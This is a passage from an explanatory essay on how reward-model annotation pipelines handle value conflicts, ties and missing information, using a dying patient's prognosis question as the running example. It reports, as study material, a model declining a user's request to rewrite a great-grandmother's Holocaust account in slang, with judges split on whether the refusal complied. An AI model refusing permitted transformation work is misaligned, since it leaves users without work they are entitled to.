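The average losses are small because a rule can pick the right candidate most of the time even if its weights are somewhat wrong. But when people followed their most important feature, the errors were mostly in one direction, with the learner giving that feature too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. Similarly, if an annotator always chose the more honest response when she was torn, a reward model trained on her choices would underestimate how much she cares about kindness.

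In the second experiment, people could report that they were undecided. Flanigan and Si compared this with discarding undecided answers, and with forced choices by people who followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The results below use thresholds of 0.4 for both indifference and conflict. The largest possible error in the weights is 2.

| Treatment of undecided answers | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
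|---|---|---|
| Forced, with ideal behaviour | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discarded | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Reported and used | 0.014 | 0.03% |

The learner that used reports of indecision brought the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions per person, while the one that used forced choices hadn't done so after 100. At thresholds of 0.6, discarding undecided answers left an error of 0.62, because the remaining answers were no longer a fair sample of the person's judgments. Forced choices did better than reported indecision only at the highest level of indecision tested, and that comparison assumes very undecided people still make perfectly well-behaved choices.

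An undecided answer can be useful because it limits the weights from both sides. Suppose a person cares only about honesty and kindness, and the blunt reply to the dying patient scores 0.6 higher on honesty and 0.6 lower on kindness than the other reply. With a conflict threshold of 0.2 and no noise, a preference for the blunt reply means only that honesty has at least 0.6 of the weight. A report of conflict means that honesty has between 0.4 and 0.6.

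The simulated learner did about as well with one general "undecided" answer as with separate answers for indifference and conflict. This is the most direct evidence against asking annotators to make the distinction, but it may not carry over to language models. The learner had every candidate's features, so it could often infer which kind of indecision "undecided" meant. If two candidates differed greatly on features it already weighted heavily, the person was probably conflicted. A reward model that compares two replies has no such list of features and would have to learn which differences matter. The simulations measured how well the learner recovered a person's weights, but developers who want to know whether a particular choice matters to the patient need the distinction even if it doesn't improve the estimated weights.

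Flanigan and Si also note that their simulated people reported indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Real annotators might press "undecided" to avoid effort. The learner in the simulations also chose questions to get a useful mix of decisive and undecided answers, so the savings could be smaller if developers choose questions at random, as large annotation projects may have to do.

### The case for a single score

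Developers have good reasons to keep ordinary reward models. These models are simpler, they work with existing comparison data, and the average losses in Flanigan and Si's first experiment suggest they often do little harm. Conflicts may also be too rare to justify a new model. At the rate Nielsen and Rigotti found in their gamble experiment, a dataset of 40,000 comparisons would contain only about 1,000 "I don't know" answers, and some of those would come from missing information rather than conflict.

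A further objection is that the trained system must still respond to the dying patient, however the reward model describes his case. Reinforcement learning with several objectives usually produces a range of systems that balance them differently, and someone still has to pick one. In Drago and colleagues' model, the system that maximises the equally weighted sum of the objectives is the same whether or not the model has learned the individual objectives correctly. A developer who always wants to maximise that sum therefore gains little from the rest of the model.

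A richer reward model doesn't resolve the conflict, as the objection rightly says, but it lets someone resolve it deliberately. If a patient asks for a frank answer, developers with separate scores for honesty and kindness can give honesty more weight in his case, which they couldn't do with a single score of zero. The small average losses are also less reassuring where conflicts are rare but serious, since the worst-case losses in the same experiment were between 17% and 39%.

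As a simpler compromise than a full multi-objective model, developers could keep the ordinary score and train a second output to predict how likely annotators are to report a conflict. This would work for any number of values without developers having to list them in advance. It wouldn't show which values conflict, but asking annotators about each value separately could. Drago and colleagues point to earlier work that collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, though none of it treated incomparability as an answer in its own right.

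The evidence from language models is still limited. Researchers have tested tie models on language-model outputs, but the ties were artificial. Drago and colleagues tested their model only on the grid, and Flanigan and Si simulated every answer. None of these experiments shows that a reward model can learn to separate near-indifference from value conflict in people's judgments of AI replies.

A direct test would train the second output on answers to a form with separate options for "it hardly matters" and "each is much better in some important way", then apply it to new pairs on which annotators split evenly when forced to choose. The predicted chance of conflict should be high for the blunt and comforting replies, and low for the two replies about eggs and for two nearly identical replies to the dying patient. If it is also high for the nearly identical replies, the model has only learned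 to recognise sad topics.

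## What an oversight pipeline should do with each case

Suppose three annotators compare a blunt reply to a dying patient with a comforting one. Two choose different replies and the third gives a rating near the middle of the scale, so the software flags the pair. Many pipelines would then buy more labels or drop the pair. Developers should first ask the annotators why they answered as they did, using a form with separate answers for ties, value conflicts and missing facts.

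| What the annotators report | What to do next | What to record for training |
|---|---|---|
| It hardly matters which reply the system uses | Stop buying labels | A tie |
| Each reply is much better in some important way | Keep the reasons and send the pair to someone who may set the priority | Nothing until someone has decided |
| They lack a fact | Supply it and ask again | The new answers |

The two replies about eggs are equally useful, so more labels would only give a better estimate of how often people click on each. If a product has to show one of them, it can pick at random or use the shorter one. But developers should keep that tie-breaker out of the training data. If they record "shorter is better" for 10,000 tied pairs, the reward model will learn to favor short replies, and the system may cut details that a patient needed.

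Developers should check for missing information before anyone discusses values, because missing information is usually easier to fix. If two replies recommend different doses of a drug, someone can look up the right dose and show it to the annotators. If the annotators still see strong reasons for each reply, the pair was also a value conflict.

Averaging the answers to the prognosis pair would record a tie, so developers should keep the individual answers and the reasons. A reviewer can then check whether a third reply would avoid the conflict, perhaps one that gives the estimate gently and also talks about comfort and family. If annotators clearly prefer it to both originals, the system can learn from that preference and nobody has to rank honesty against kindness. This won't always work, since some patients don't want to hear an estimate at all.

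In those cases, someone with the authority to set a priority has to decide. The patient can decide for his own conversation. The developer can set a default for patients who haven't said what they want, preferably with advice from people who care for the dying. Being assigned this pair doesn't give an annotator the authority to decide for everyone.

### What more labels can settle

More labels help when annotators are trying to establish the same fact and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each independently has a 70% chance of identifying the correct dose, the majority is right 84% of the time with five annotators, 95% with 15 and 98% with 25. If everyone guesses, the figure stays at 50%. If they all rely on the same outdated leaflet, more labels make a wrong answer look certain.

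For the prognosis pair, more labels give a more precise estimate of the share of annotators who choose each reply. The standard error is about ten percentage points with 25 labels and one point with 2,500. If the true share choosing the blunt reply is 50%, the extra labels only confirm that annotators are split about evenly. If it is 55%, they make it almost certain that a majority favours the blunt reply, but they don't show that the other 45% were wrong about what this patient needs.

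Developers can reasonably settle some questions of value by majority vote if the voters know they are setting a policy and the people it affects have a say. Annotators who choose between two replies may not know that their choice will shape thousands of other conversations. Developers who want a vote should put the general question to a suitable group and explain how they will use the result.

### Checking and extending the rules

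A reviewer should first check whether the developer has already settled the conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids lying by default, including white lies. It also forbids deliberately leaving out facts that would change what the user believes. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. In the approved reply, the model is sympathetic but admits that it can't predict her answer, while in the rejected reply it promises that she will forgive them.

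The comforting reply leaves out the estimate the dying patient asked for, so it would probably break this rule. Annotators may be as torn as before, but a reviewer working from this document only has to apply an existing decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company deliberately settled the clash between "Do not lie" and "Be warm" in writing.

The Model Spec settles many other conflicts by rank. Root-level rules, which users and developers can't override, come first, and guidelines that context alone can override come last. If two root-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is a sensible precaution against catastrophic mistakes, but it would be a poor way to settle the patient's case, because silence also leaves him without an answer. The rule against lying has a lower rank, and a user can explicitly override it.

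Some value conflicts remain. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and collected answers from 12 models. They rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and found that the models disagreed widely on more than 70,000 requests. Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. By the judges' majority vote, all five failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

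Some of these failures came from contradictory principles. If a user asks for information with both legitimate and dangerous uses, answering may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the instruction to assume good intentions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms then have to resolve the conflict themselves.

Disagreement between models is an easy way to find gaps in a set of rules, but it isn't enough to identify a value conflict. In one case, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges found every reply compliant. The rules didn't conflict there, but they set no standard for how helpful a refusal should be.

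In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues looked for conflicts in the comparisons that developers train on. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge pairs of replies on 21 principles separately, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, and allowed it to report no clear preference. They called a pair a conflict if two principles favoured different replies, and indifferent if no principle favoured either. In two public safety datasets, conflicts made up 15% to 20% of pairs.

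Asking about each principle separately reveals reasons that a single choice doesn't show. But the method records only which reply each principle favours, not by how much. The egg replies would count as conflict if GPT-4o noticed both small differences and as indifference if it noticed neither. Wang also objects that opposing principles don't make two options incommensurable, since a person may still have a clear preference. Rewriting the principles wouldn't remove the need for decisions either. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would reduce indifference but create more conflict, while narrower principles could do the reverse.

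Courts face the same difficulty and deal with it partly through precedent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that decided cases make the law more complete over time, while AI developers generally lack robust tools for resolving ambiguity in their safety specifications. Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes ranking the principles and adding approved examples from edge cases. A written decision on the prognosis pair might be:

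> "If a patient asks how long he has left, give the honest estimate gently and explain how uncertain it is. If he has said he doesn't want numbers, respect that. This rule does not cover questions from relatives."

The record should also include the reasons on both sides, who decided, and when to review the rule. A later reviewer can use the reasons to judge a case that the rule's author didn't foresee, such as a patient who asks for numbers and then changes his mind. The review date is needed because rules will need revising. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a living document that changes as OpenAI finds new cases that need a rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list another update in August 2026 that, among other changes, clarified how models should handle false premises.

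*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a reason to rely less on rules: a model with good judgment should, in principle, cope better with new and changing circumstances. This is a fair objection to a long list of rigid rules, but OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't show how to trade off one value against another. Also, if a model is told only to be helpful and safe, the public has no specific decision to dispute.

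### When to ask the user

Suppose half of all patients give honesty a weight of 1.5 and kindness a weight of 0.5, and the other half do the reverse. The better reply to the prognosis question then differs between the two groups, and a patient who gets the wrong one loses 3. A system that guesses will be wrong half the time, so the average loss is 1.5. For the egg replies, the average loss is 0.05. Asking the user is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than the interruption causes, which could easily be true for the prognosis question but not for the egg question.

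Asking the user works best when they bear most of the consequences, have time to answer and are choosing between acceptable replies. If a reply could harm other people, the user's preference isn't enough to settle the matter.

The question can also do harm. "Do you want to hear the estimate?" suggests to the patient that the news is bad, and since he has just asked how long he has, it may also sound evasive. It would be better to ask earlier in the conversation how much detail he generally wants. Flanigan and Si propose something similar for preference learning. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities, in text and structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

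A system also shouldn't turn every question into a dilemma. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity. OpenAI's example is a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

### Can an optimising agent recognise a hard choice?

In the pipeline described so far, people report the conflicts. Wang argues that AI agents can't recognise hard choices themselves as long as developers design them as optimisers. An agent that adds up weighted objectives will always rate one option better or the two equal.

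Some agents instead use Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option that no alternative beats on one objective without losing on another. This doesn't help either, because it can keep two options that a person finds exactly equal as well as options that are easy to choose between, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the options also doesn't help, because uncertainty, equality and incommensurability can all produce an even spread.

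Wang thinks this causes three problems. The first is blockage, because developers can't align an agent by giving it an exact exchange rate between values if no such rate is correct. Even experts who agreed on everything might find several weightings acceptable. The second is untrustworthiness. People would find something wrong with Sartre's student if he chose easily between his mother and the Free French, and they may feel the same about an agent that never finds a choice hard. The third is unreliability, because an agent that learns from human choices can mistake an arbitrary pick for a preference.

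Unreliability is the most serious of these for an annotation pipeline because it directly affects the training data. Blockage is less of an obstacle than it seems, since a developer can adopt one weighting as a policy without claiming that it is the only correct one, just as a town does when it sets a speed limit. The worry about trust is the weakest, since Wang concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that never finds a choice hard.

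A reward model's second output, trained to predict people's reports of conflict, could serve as a separate detector. Wang doubts that annotators can supply the labels, and also considers predicting what people find hard very different from deliberating about it. But a detector in a pipeline only has to send the right pairs to people who will deliberate.

Wang also sketches a way for an agent to identify hard choices using an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. Each set of weights represents an acceptable way to balance the objectives, and a choice is hard if the models rank different options first. The idea builds on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

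The ensemble has the same weakness as a set of utility functions. If its weights on honesty range from 0.8 to 1.2, like those of the annotator described earlier, its models disagree about both running examples, so it would classify the choice between the egg replies as hard too. To separate the pairs, developers should also require a large disagreement, such as a difference of at least 0.5 between the highest and lowest advantage. The difference is 0.08 for the eggs and 2.4 for the patient, so only the patient's pair would count as hard.

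They would still have to decide which weights are acceptable. If they allowed only weights from 0.99 to 1.01, the difference for the patient's pair would fall to 0.12 and the ensemble would miss the conflict. The models must also differ because of their values rather than because they had too little training data. Wang leaves the engineering to others and expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

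Even if an agent can recognise a hard choice, someone has to resolve it. Wang takes resolving a choice to mean deliberating until one prefers an option, which may involve changing one's objectives. Sartre's student would remake himself by deciding to fight, but not by flipping a coin. No known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in the way people do. Wang is also unsure whether this ability is desirable, since an agent might adopt harmful objectives.

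The alternatives are to pick at random or hand the choice to a person. Wang doesn't object to a random pick between Lisbon and Barcelona, but thinks randomising more serious choices weakens accountability. Handing over the choice isn't always practical. For example, a self-driving car can't consult its passengers about every hard trade-off.

Much of that difficulty goes away if people set rules in advance, as in one of Wang's own examples. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers and identified those that were worse than another rule on some measure and better on none. They left policymakers to choose among the rest, which balanced deaths, regional fairness and transport distance differently. Once policymakers choose a rule, it ranks the candidates for every liver without further debate.

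An annotation pipeline has even more time, because no patient is waiting while reviewers discuss a training example. The reviewers may still be torn after writing a rule, in which case they haven't resolved the choice in Wang's sense. But patients will at least get consistent treatment under a rule that someone has explained and can revise.

### What escalation costs

Let p be the probability that a flagged pair is a value conflict, L the loss from settling it wrongly, and c the cost of a review. If a review would prevent that loss, escalate when

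p × L > c

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 5% of 10,000 pairs are conflicts. A cheap flag, based on reversals or middling ratings, catches 70% of them but also 30% of the other pairs:

conflicts flagged = 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 350

other pairs flagged = 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 2,850

Only 350 of the 3,200 flagged pairs, or 11%, are conflicts. At $20 per review, escalating all 3,200 is worthwhile only if a wrong settlement costs more than about $183.

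A second question can improve these odds. For 50 cents per pair, annotators could rate the reasons on each side and the harm of a wrong choice. Suppose their ratings identify 80% of conflicts and mistake 4% of other pairs for conflicts, and that these rates are the same whether or not the cheap flag caught the pair.

| Method | Reviews | Conflicts found | Share of reviews that are conflicts | Total cost |
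|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flagged pair | 3,200 | 350 | 11% | $64,000 |
| Ask the second question about flagged pairs only | 394 | 280 | 71% | $9,480 |
| Ask the second question about every pair | 780 | 400 | 51% | $20,600 |

Reviewing every flagged pair is the worst option, since asking about every pair costs a third as much and finds more conflicts. Asking only about flagged pairs is cheapest, but it misses 120 conflicts that asking about every pair would find for an extra $11,120. Asking about every pair is therefore better if missing a conflict costs more than about $93.

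The result depends heavily on how common conflicts are. If conflicts made up 15% of all pairs, the low end of the range Buyl and colleagues found, they would make up 29% of flagged pairs. But Buyl and colleagues count any pair on which two principles conflict, even if people would find the choice easy. Developers should therefore measure the rate on their own data by reviewing a random sample that includes unflagged pairs.

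The loss L is harder to estimate. It can be much larger than the harm in one conversation, because a trained system may make the same mistake with everyone who asks a similar question. A mistake that does $1 of harm in each of 10,000 conversations does $10,000 of harm in total. Grouping similar pairs reduces the reviewers' work. If the 280 conflicts in the second row fall into 20 kinds, reviewers can write 20 rules instead of making 280 separate decisions.

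### Automated judges

Many developers now use language models to compare replies because the models cost less than human raters. A model that returns one confident score can hide a value conflict, because the score doesn't show which value weighed more in the result. The three automated judges that Zhang and colleagues used agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, depending on the pair.

In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal compliant because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back in the user's interest. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because users are allowed to have their own material transformed. A developer using only one of these judges would have seen a clear verdict and no sign of a conflict.

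A majority vote also hides such disagreements. On the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time under a majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection is enough to fail a reply. Developers should keep the minority verdicts and treat them as a reason for human review.

Models may also settle conflicts differently from people. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles by how strongly annotators and models favoured each one when principles conflicted. On one dataset, GPT-4o ordered 35% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. Two reward models trained on the annotators' choices differed from the annotators on only 14% and 21% of pairs, but the language models trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%. Developers therefore need to check the finished system as well as the reward model.

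Human annotators went against the principles on 29% of the pairs in that dataset where all the relevant principles favoured the same reply. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets these cases as annotators misreading or ignoring the principles, and concludes that the principles developers write down can differ significantly from those annotators enforce. Some of these cases could also be GPT-4o's mistakes, since it decided which reply each principle favoured. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that it agrees with its own judgments.

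### The effect on reviewers

If answering "I can't say which is better" ends a task early, tired annotators will overuse it. If it leads to several unpaid questions, they will avoid it. Developers should pay for the extra time and include some pairs with a clear answer to identify annotators who choose "can't say" indiscriminately. A quota on "can't say" answers would be a mistake because some annotators get more hard pairs than others.

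Better filtering also concentrates painful cases on fewer people. In the illustrative figures, someone who judges 40 random pairs a day sees about two conflicts, while a reviewer who gets only pairs that passed both filters sees about 28. Some of these may involve dying patients, abuse or suicide. One person in the kidney interviews expected to lose sleep over a single hypothetical choice.

Developers can limit how many such cases a person sees in a day, mix in easy ones, and let people pass a case on without losing pay. Groups should make the decisions that become rules, so that no one bears the responsibility alone. The calculation of when to escalate should include the cost of these protections. If they raise the price of a review from $20 to $30, escalating a pair that has passed both filters is worthwhile when a wrong settlement would cost more than about $42, instead of $28.
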